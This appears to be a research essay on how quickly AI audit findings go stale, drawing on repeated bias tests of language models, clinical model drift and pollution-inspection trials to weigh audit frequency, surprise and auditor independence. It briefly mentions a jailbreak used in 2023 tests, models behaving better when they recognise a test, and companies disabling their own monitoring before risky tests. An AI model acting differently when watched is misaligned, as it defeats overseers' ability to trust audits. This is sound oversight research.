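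Facchini tested models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral on 14 September 2025. Exactly a year later, he tested the models then available and added one from Anthropic. Five weeks after that, he ran the tests a third time with five more startups. The study used 248,400 calls in all.

By the second date, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way as before. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and Mistral had retired its model the day before. Together AI, the platform Facchini used to access DeepSeek's model, had stopped offering it in May. An audit of any of these three could have described a model in use for at most eight or nine months of the year. The three withdrawals happened within three weeks of each other, so they do not look much like independent random events.

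For GPT-4.1, Facchini could compare results from two dates a year apart, using the same model name and identical prompts. Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more than other founders on the first date and €12,966 more on the second. To compare such gaps between models, he used Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. The standard deviation was about €36,000 in 2025, so *d* was 16,950 / 36,000 ≈ 0.47. In 2026, *d* was 0.37. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would have received more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63 percent of the time in 2025 and 60 percent in 2026.

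The elite premium was one of nine effects. The others were the effect of the founder's gender, five comparisons between origins, and two between university countries. In a joint test, the overall pattern differed between the two dates (p = 0.005); chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times.

The evidence for each separate effect was weaker. Facchini corrected for the number of tests, since running nine raises the chance of a false alarm. In the strictest version, he also counted each of the 36 founder names as one independent piece of evidence, because a model may react to a particular name. None of the nine changes was statistically significant in that version. Even the premium for French names, which fell from *d* = 0.30 to zero, had a corrected p-value of 0.131, and the elite premium had one of 0.585. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that GPT-4.1's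 behaviour changed, but it cannot establish which effect changed.

It also provides some evidence of stability. Further tests ruled out a change as large as 0.20 in five of the nine effects, including the elite premium. A regulator could still have relied on the 2025 audit to know that the premium was substantial, but probably not to know its size to within 0.05.

### Changes within five weeks

Facchini repeated the September 2026 tests in October to see how much a model varies over a short time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, with an elite premium of 0.37 in September and 0.38 in October. For that premium and three other effects, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks, so ordinary variation is a less likely explanation for those yearly changes. For three others, including the premium for women, the two changes were similar.

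Four other models kept the same names between September and October. Two of them, from DeepSeek and Mistral, showed no statistically significant change after correction. The premium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so Facchini attributes the drop to instability.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is the clearest case of change. Its premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the rise remained significant after the correction. In euros, the gap nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000. The increase in *d* was proportionally smaller because the amounts also became more spread out. The responses carried the same model name on both dates, so a customer who logged the name would have seen no difference. But Facchini repeated each model's run only once, so he could not tell whether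 this was a lasting change or unusually large noise.

### When a new model replaces the audited one

Facchini also compared the four original models with their providers' newer ones and found that the pattern of effects differed in every pair. DeepSeek's original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among funded founders, gave them about €30,000 more. For its successor, the gaps were 33 points and about €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

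The choice of measure can also mislead in the other direction, as it does for Mistral's pair. The premium rose from *d* = 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap fell from about €24,000 to €20,000, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. In three of the four pairs, the two models were tested a year apart, so any change in how the provider ran the older model during that time would also affect the comparison. The OpenAI models were tested on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in the elite premium was no longer significant after correction.

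One finding that did last is that language models favour founders from elite universities. This elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the main test, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. It was also statistically supported in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six startups, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reported the premium in 2025 would still have been right in October 2026, but any estimate of its size would have held only for a particular model, date and startup, since the size also differed between startups tested within the same two days.

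The study has other limits. The responses from 2025 do not record which model produced them, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 was used is the code that requested it. Facchini also cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the way it ran GPT-4.1 or substituted a different model under the same name. He did not check whether people associate the 36 names with the intended origins, and each origin had only three names per gender. Finally, the study used a single invented task, and the elite premium was large to begin with, whereas a smaller bias could change direction more easily.

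### Notice from the provider

An auditor could plan around these changes if providers announced them early enough. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six companies in October 2026 and compared their stated notice periods with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider | Stated notice before retiring a model | Notice given in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
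| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in use |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |

The table covers ordinary models, and some providers promise less notice for previews or specialised versions. In both cases where the stated period could be compared with actual practice, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. None of the contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. The stated periods appear in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time.

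Three months would still be enough to audit a successor before switching to it. A change under the same name is a harder problem, because customers may get no notice of it. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service with the same parameters and a new safety filter. On 8 October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded this in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have seen the entry.

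### Evidence anchoring

Facchini explains these results with a theory he calls evidence anchoring. Under this theory, how long an audit finding can serve as evidence depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation answerable for the system also controls changes to it. The elite premium seems to belong to the class, perhaps because the models learned from similar data. But its size was measured in one model, which the provider can change. If the provider does, the bias continues but the evidence for it is out of date, and the organisation that relies on the audit may not know.

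He proposes two remedies. Auditors could test a property across all of a provider's successive models, so that the result still holds when one model replaces another. Or regulators could give control back to customers by requiring providers to announce changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify in every response which model produced it. A retirement notice or redirect would then trigger a new audit. He also advises customers to keep exact records of their own prompts, so that they can distinguish a change in the test from a change in the model.

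The first remedy works only for findings about direction. New York City's one-year rule, for example, requires an impact ratio for a particular tool, which can't be calculated from knowing that most hiring models lean the same way. The second remedy would show when a model had been replaced, but Claude's premium changed while the model name in its responses stayed the same. An identifier would have to cover filters, settings and infrastructure as well as parameters to reveal such a change. Otherwise, the customer would still need to test for changes from outside.

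Facchini acknowledges that he developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. Those data are consistent with it but do not test it independently. He also studied only properties of a whole class in models that a provider controls, so there is no evidence yet for the theory's claims about the other combinations.

### Two versions of ChatGPT in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had already asked whether the "same" model stays the same, by testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the first published results, in which GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6 percent of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4 percent in June.

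*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. The paper also tested 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version almost always guessed prime and the June version almost always guessed composite. It concluded that GPT-4 had changed its guess rather than lost an ability.

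In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, when it classified 98.7 percent of the numbers as composite. The March figure is much better than guessing and seems to contradict the critics, probably because they had left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised test included easy ones such as 16,450, which the March version identified as even. The size of the decline therefore depended heavily on which numbers the researchers chose.

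The critics had a similar objection to the programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52 percent for the earlier version to 70 percent for the June version. Software that ran the answers automatically would have broken in June, although the code had improved. Auditors could have learned little about one of these properties from a finding about the other.

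Other results are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of opinion survey questions in March and 22.1 percent in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering them, but 27 percent of its opinions changed. Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and the two runs differed on only 2.8 percent of questions in March and 7.0 percent in June. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the change.

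The comparison was between two dated versions, so it shows what can happen when a provider updates a model, not that a fixed version drifts. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps. For example, its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58 to 48 percent between March and April. The scores changed little between April and May, then shifted again between June and July, which suggests new versions. Such sudden changes fit the audit-interval formula better than gradual drift would.

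More recent models can still change quickly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. This is an important exception to Facchini's result that the direction lasts. The same paper notes that none of these studies stated how small a change its measurements could detect.

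### Clinical prediction models

Hospitals have used prediction models for much longer than chatbots, so researchers can follow the same frozen model for a decade. They usually check its discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure, the c-statistic, is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration means that the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 5 percent, about five of them should have the outcome.

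EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the beginning, 4.1 percent of patients died and the model predicted 5.6 percent. By the end, 2.8 percent died and it predicted 7.6 percent. The c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

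A surgeon could therefore still have used the model in 2011 to tell which of two patients was at greater risk, but its estimate of a patient's own risk would have been almost three times too high. The error would also have undermined hospital audits, because a hospital where 5 percent of patients died would have had fewer deaths than the model predicted, even though its death rate was nearly twice the average.

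Researchers found the same combination of stable discrimination and worsening calibration in models trained to predict kidney injury among patients in US veterans' hospitals. They used 2003 admissions to build seven models, ranging from ordinary regression to neural networks, and tested them on admissions from each of the next nine years. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the c-statistic, which measures discrimination, stayed around 0.75 while every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The actual rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7 to 6.2 percent, and the patients had become older and more likely to have cancer or diabetes. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that models of death within 30 days of admission also kept their discrimination and lost calibration.

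A model's discrimination doesn't always last. *Identifying and evaluating barriers for the implementation of machine learning* describes an experiment with intensive care data in which drift reduced the equivalent measure from 0.86 to 0.70 for a kidney injury model, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 for models that predict whether patients will return to intensive care. The record of the veterans' hospital models would therefore have been a poor guide to this kidney injury model.

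The audit-interval formula suits EuroSCORE badly because the model's error grew over many years. When drift is gradual, an auditor can instead set the interval by dividing the error they will accept by the speed of the drift. EuroSCORE's predictions were 1.37 times the actual death rate at the start and 2.71 times at the end, so the ratio grew by about 7 percent a year. After a correction, drift at that speed would have taken a little over three years to make the predictions 25 percent too high, so an annual audit would have been ample.

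Drift isn't always so steady. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) conclude that hospitals should update models when their performance declines rapidly, not only once or twice a year.

An auditor can't check calibration as often as they like. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients who had the outcome. If the outcome is death and 2.8 percent of patients die, that means about 3,600 to 7,100 operations. A hospital that performs 1,000 a year would need more than three years to collect the smaller number, and by then the earliest cases might no longer represent its patients, so it would have to pool its data with other hospitals.

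### Which findings last

In both the language and clinical models, findings about direction and rank order tended to last longer than findings about size. This should hold only when an effect is large compared with the usual changes. The premium for French names started at *d* = 0.30 and disappeared in a year, but a premium of 0.88 could shrink by the same amount and remain large. Amsterdam's bias reversed, as did the behaviour that Kirgis and colleagues measured. Whether a pass or fail result lasts also depends on the margin, so a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.95 can change much more than one with 0.81 before it fails.

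Findings about averages can also last longer than findings about individual answers. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but 27.9 percent of its answers changed. A March audit of its overall accuracy would still have been roughly correct in June, but a doctor who had checked its answer to a particular question in March could not have assumed it would give the same one.

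For safety, the difference between ability and behaviour may matter most. Critics of the GPT-4 study argued that a model gets its abilities from an expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat, and that cheaper later training changes whether the model displays them. When the researchers used a well-known trick to get around GPT-4's restrictions in the 2023 tests, it directly answered 78 percent of sensitive questions in March but only 31 percent in June. The June version could probably still produce the answers. By this argument, a finding that a model can help with something dangerous should last longer than a finding that it refuses to. A finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability is less durable, since developers now also use reinforcement learning to improve abilities after the first stage.

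### Data for a defensible interval

To justify an interval, an auditor would need to know how often findings of the same kind become false in similar systems. An auditor who returns at intervals has the same problem as a search engine, which, as *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) notes, cannot know when or how often a page changed between visits. Several changes may look like one. If a fraction *p* of findings have changed after an interval *T*, and changes arrive at random and do not cancel out, a better estimate of the annual rate than *p* / *T* is:

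r = −ln(1 − p) / T

Facchini's five-week repeats show how little existing data can establish. Five models kept their names, and one of them changed robustly within 34 days, which implies a rate of about 2.4 changes a year. At that rate, a finding from an annual audit would be true 38 percent of the time. But with only five models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one change in 18 years to more than one a month, which is wide enough to support almost any audit interval.

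A better study would repeat the same test on many systems and set in advance how large a change counts as material. It would also run each test twice on the same day, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, so that noise is not counted as change. Records of versions, settings and users would help identify what caused a change, and knowing the cause could justify auditing after certain events instead of on a fixed date.

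Suppose such a study found that ten of 40 hiring tools had changed materially after three months. The estimated rate would be about 1.15 changes per tool per year, and an audit roughly every five months would keep a finding true 80 percent of the time. However, the confidence interval for the time between audits would run from less than three months to ten months. With 400 tools and the same proportion of changes, it would narrow to between four and six months.

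## Whether inspecting more often changes behaviour

Quarterly audits produce more recent findings than annual ones. Frequent audits might also make developers more careful, because they expect an inspection soon. Researchers have hardly tested this on AI companies. The best evidence comes from pollution control, where researchers have measured what factories emit when no inspector is present and have run several randomised trials.

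### Inspections on known dates

The US Clean Air Act sets limits on particles in outdoor air. A county that exceeds them faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose approval for highway projects. Measuring particles takes a lot of manual work, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure on only one day in six. It publishes the dates before the year begins.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to estimate pollution on the five days in six when monitors were off, at 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 percent in counties where pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and there was no gap where it had been far below the limit.

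The gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. When a site closed, the gap around it disappeared because pollution rose on the days it used to monitor. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Local governments seem to have played a part. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to issue an alert asking residents to drive less or save energy.

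A gap of 7 percent can hide a violation. If pollution is 7 percent higher on the five unmonitored days, the monitored days understate the average by about 5.5 percent. A county that maintained this gap all year with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6, and so meet the limit of 15.

At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 percent and could have been due to chance. Sites that measured every day had no gap. Daily measurement cost about $41,000 per site a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six. However, the EPA often chose more frequent schedules for more polluted areas, so comparing sites is less reliable than comparing days at the same site. The study also can't show the effect of surprise measurements, because the EPA published the dates for every site that measured intermittently.

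The main result probably applies to AI audits with announced dates. A developer that expected an auditor in the first week of March could tighten its chatbot's safety filter that week and loosen it afterwards. This would cost much less than slowing down a factory, so the gap between behaviour during and outside audits could be larger. Surprise audits would make this kind of preparation harder, but they would not stop a model from behaving better when it recognises a test.

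### Doubling the number of inspections

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator on a trial that raised inspections at a randomly chosen group of factories from an average of about two a year to four. The project hired recently retired staff of the regulator to make the extra visits.

An early analysis, in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), found that inspectors cited these factories for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. But the factories' pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than the control group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The final paper, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), concludes that the extra inspections increased compliance only slightly.

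In the first publication, the researchers thought extra inspections had little effect because a penalty was still several steps away. In the 2018 one, they put more weight on which factories the inspectors visited. When the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half the factories less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. The trial assigned the extra visits at random, so inspectors found fewer extreme violators on them. In a simulation based on the trial, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

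Both explanations may be correct, but the threefold difference is less certain than the trial's direct result because it comes from a model of the regulator's behaviour. The trial also did not test the effect of surprise, since the lottery decided which factories received more visits but did not determine whether they knew the dates.

The trial suggests that extra audits shouldn't be spread evenly across AI systems. An auditor with 50 more days a year would probably prevent more harm by spending them on the most dangerous systems, if the auditor knows which those are. The Gujarat regulator often didn't know which plants polluted most, because its information was poor.

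### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also requires highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, based on three visits. A factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors presumably made up some of the results.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this arrangement at about half of 473 factories for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

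Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit, often just below it. The reform reduced these false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on hiring more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties.

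This is about twice the estimated effect of doubling inspections, but the estimate for inspections is too imprecise to show that the reform worked better. The reform did not require auditors to visit more often, though the technicians' checks were extra visits. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they could not tell how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

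The findings are relevant to New York City's bias audits, where employers also choose and pay the auditor. In both cases, someone else can repeat the measurement to check the auditor's report. Checking an audit of a frontier model is harder, because two competent auditors can disagree about whether the model is deceptive. A regulator could instead plant known faults in a test system and base part of the auditor's pay on how many the auditor finds.

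### Continuous monitoring with and without penalties

A later trial in Surat, a city in Gujarat, tested continuous monitoring. Factories had to install devices that measured the particles leaving their chimneys and sent the data to the regulator in real time. According to EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, a lottery determined when each of 373 factories joined.

Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, found no difference in emissions between factories that reported their data and those that did not. This may be because factories in the control group were also installing the monitoring devices, which may have changed their behaviour too, or because the regulator could not punish a factory based on the data.

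The regulator could only respond in steps. If a factory exceeded the limit and was among the week's five worst, it received a text message and an email. After a second such week it received a letter, and after a third the regulator called a meeting. After a fourth, an inspector visited to take a sample by hand, and only that sample could lead to closure. A factory that exceeded the limit every week but was never among the five worst would have faced none of these steps.

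The regulator later attached penalties to the same kind of data. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) studied 318 factories in and around Surat, all of which had to install monitoring devices. They randomly placed 162 of the factories in a market where each needed permits for the particles it emitted. Factories could trade permits, and any that had too few at the end of a four-to-six-week period had to pay a fine.

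The factories in the market emitted 20 to 30 percent less than the control group. They held enough permits 99 percent of the time, whereas only 66 percent of factories had met the ordinary standards before the trial. Monitoring alone cannot explain the difference, because the regulator required monitors in both groups. But the fines may not explain all of it either, because the cap on permits turned out to be stricter than the ordinary rules and the regulator tightened it further during the trial.

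Older evidence from the United States also suggests that penalties matter more than inspections. Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimate that a fine for water pollution reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, and that one more fine improved compliance much more than one more inspection. Other factories in the state responded almost as strongly as the one fined. In the Surat market, the regulator likewise established its reputation by fining a couple of factories in the first period.

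Continuous monitoring also works only while the monitor is on. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether US air monitors tended to shut down when local governments expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, it found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is a reason to treat missing data as a possible violation, though it does not prove intent. Surat's regulator treated missing data this way by warning the factories that reported the smallest share of their data, if that share was below 85 percent.

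An AI company that runs its own auditing software could likewise switch it off before a risky test. Regulators could require an explanation for every gap in the record and fine companies for unexplained ones. Basing penalties on the measurements themselves would be harder than in Surat, because a kilogram of particles is the same at every factory, while AI companies have no common unit for deception or weak security.

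### Inspectors who stay on site

Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have long stationed inspectors at the companies they oversee. The evidence about these inspectors comes from individual failures rather than trials, so it can show what may go wrong but not whether resident inspectors prevent more harm than visiting ones.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid in one place, leaving only the thin inner lining. The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits and clogged air filters. The inspectors had not understood what the signs meant and had not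 fully described them to colleagues who might have.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had teams working inside large banks. It later asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described the New York Fed's culture as too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed said they had seen examiners start to adopt a bank's point of view within weeks. Such interviews are good evidence that the problem existed, but not of how common it was.

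Regulators usually rotate inspectors, which limits how close they become to a company's staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has normally limited inspectors to seven years at one plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, replaces the leaders of its teams at large banks every five years. But each new inspector has to learn how the company works, and if deference can develop within weeks, a limit of several years is too long to prevent it.

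The Davis-Besse case supports GovAI's idea of having colleagues based elsewhere review embedded evaluators' findings, provided the review includes details that seem unimportant. Unlike these evaluators, nuclear inspectors have the advantage of working for a regulator that can shut down the plant.

### What frequent AI audits would cost

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At level 3, they make still fewer assumptions. At level 4, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

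The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The lowest level costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and continuous access costs roughly several million dollars a year.

At those prices, four level 1 audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. Having a second team repeat one annual audit in five, chosen at random, would add an average of $60,000 to $120,000 per audit if the repeat cost as much as the original. Experience in Gujarat suggests starting with the repeat audits, because a company gains little from four reports a year if it can choose an auditor who will overlook its faults.

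Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent research into other ways of paying for audits. They propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Such a body could do some of what the unannounced checks did in Gujarat. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because it requires several equally capable auditors, and few organisations can audit a frontier developer.

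A company can also use internal auditors who report directly to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider annual, quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits. More frequent audits keep the evidence relevant, but developers and safety staff have to spend more time answering the auditors' questions.

| What internal auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
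|---|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour and abilities | Fast | High | High |
| Security, monitoring and access controls | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Decision-making and board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. If the ratings are right, the findings that need renewing most often are also the most expensive to renew. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a model's behaviour would miss two or three releases. A quarterly audit would keep up, but it would take time from the few specialists who test models before release. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend auditing different subjects at different frequencies.

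Internal auditors can see sensitive information with less risk of a leak, and they already know the company. But the company pays their salaries, which is the kind of dependence the Gujarat reform removed. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal head of audit could bring in outside specialists. The specialists would add expertise, but they would be independent only if the company could not replace them when it disliked their findings.

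### A trial for AI audits

Of the three factors, the auditor's incentives have the strongest support, because the Gujarat reform led to more honest reports and less pollution. Frequency has much weaker support, since doubling inspections achieved little and continuous monitoring had no detectable effect until the regulator attached fines. Evidence from the US air monitors suggests that very frequent checks can stop companies from behaving well only on inspection days. Unpredictability would probably help for the same reason, but none of these studies compared surprise inspections with announced ones.

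A trial could test all three on companies that use AI chatbots for customer service. There are many such companies, and each controls its own chatbot's instructions, filters and access to data. Researchers would randomly assign each company to either one or four audits a year, to announced or surprise dates, and to an auditor it hires itself or one that a central fund assigns, pays and checks. This gives eight groups, and every company contributes to all three comparisons. The penalties for a bad result would have to be the same in every group, and severe enough to influence how companies behave.

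The researchers would also need their own measure of behaviour, as Zou had with the satellite. They could pose as customers throughout the year and record how often each chatbot reveals personal data or gives false information about refunds. Neither the companies nor the auditors would see these results until the trial ended, because otherwise the tests would become another form of inspection.

A simple comparison would need about 710 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.21 standard deviations at the 5 percent significance level. That is the size of the pollution reduction in Gujarat. Repeated measurements before and after the trial began could reduce the number of companies needed. Testing whether the factors interact, for example whether surprise matters more when audits are rare, would take about four times as many companies for an effect of the same size.

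There are far too few frontier developers for such a trial, but an embedded evaluator could run a smaller one inside a single company. The evaluator would choose inspection days at random and announce half of them a week in advance. Using logs that the company could not alter, the evaluator would check whether the company's monitors covered more of its AI agents' work on announced days than on surprise or uninspected ones. Higher coverage on announced days would be direct evidence that the company behaved differently when it expected an inspection, though the result might not apply to other developers.
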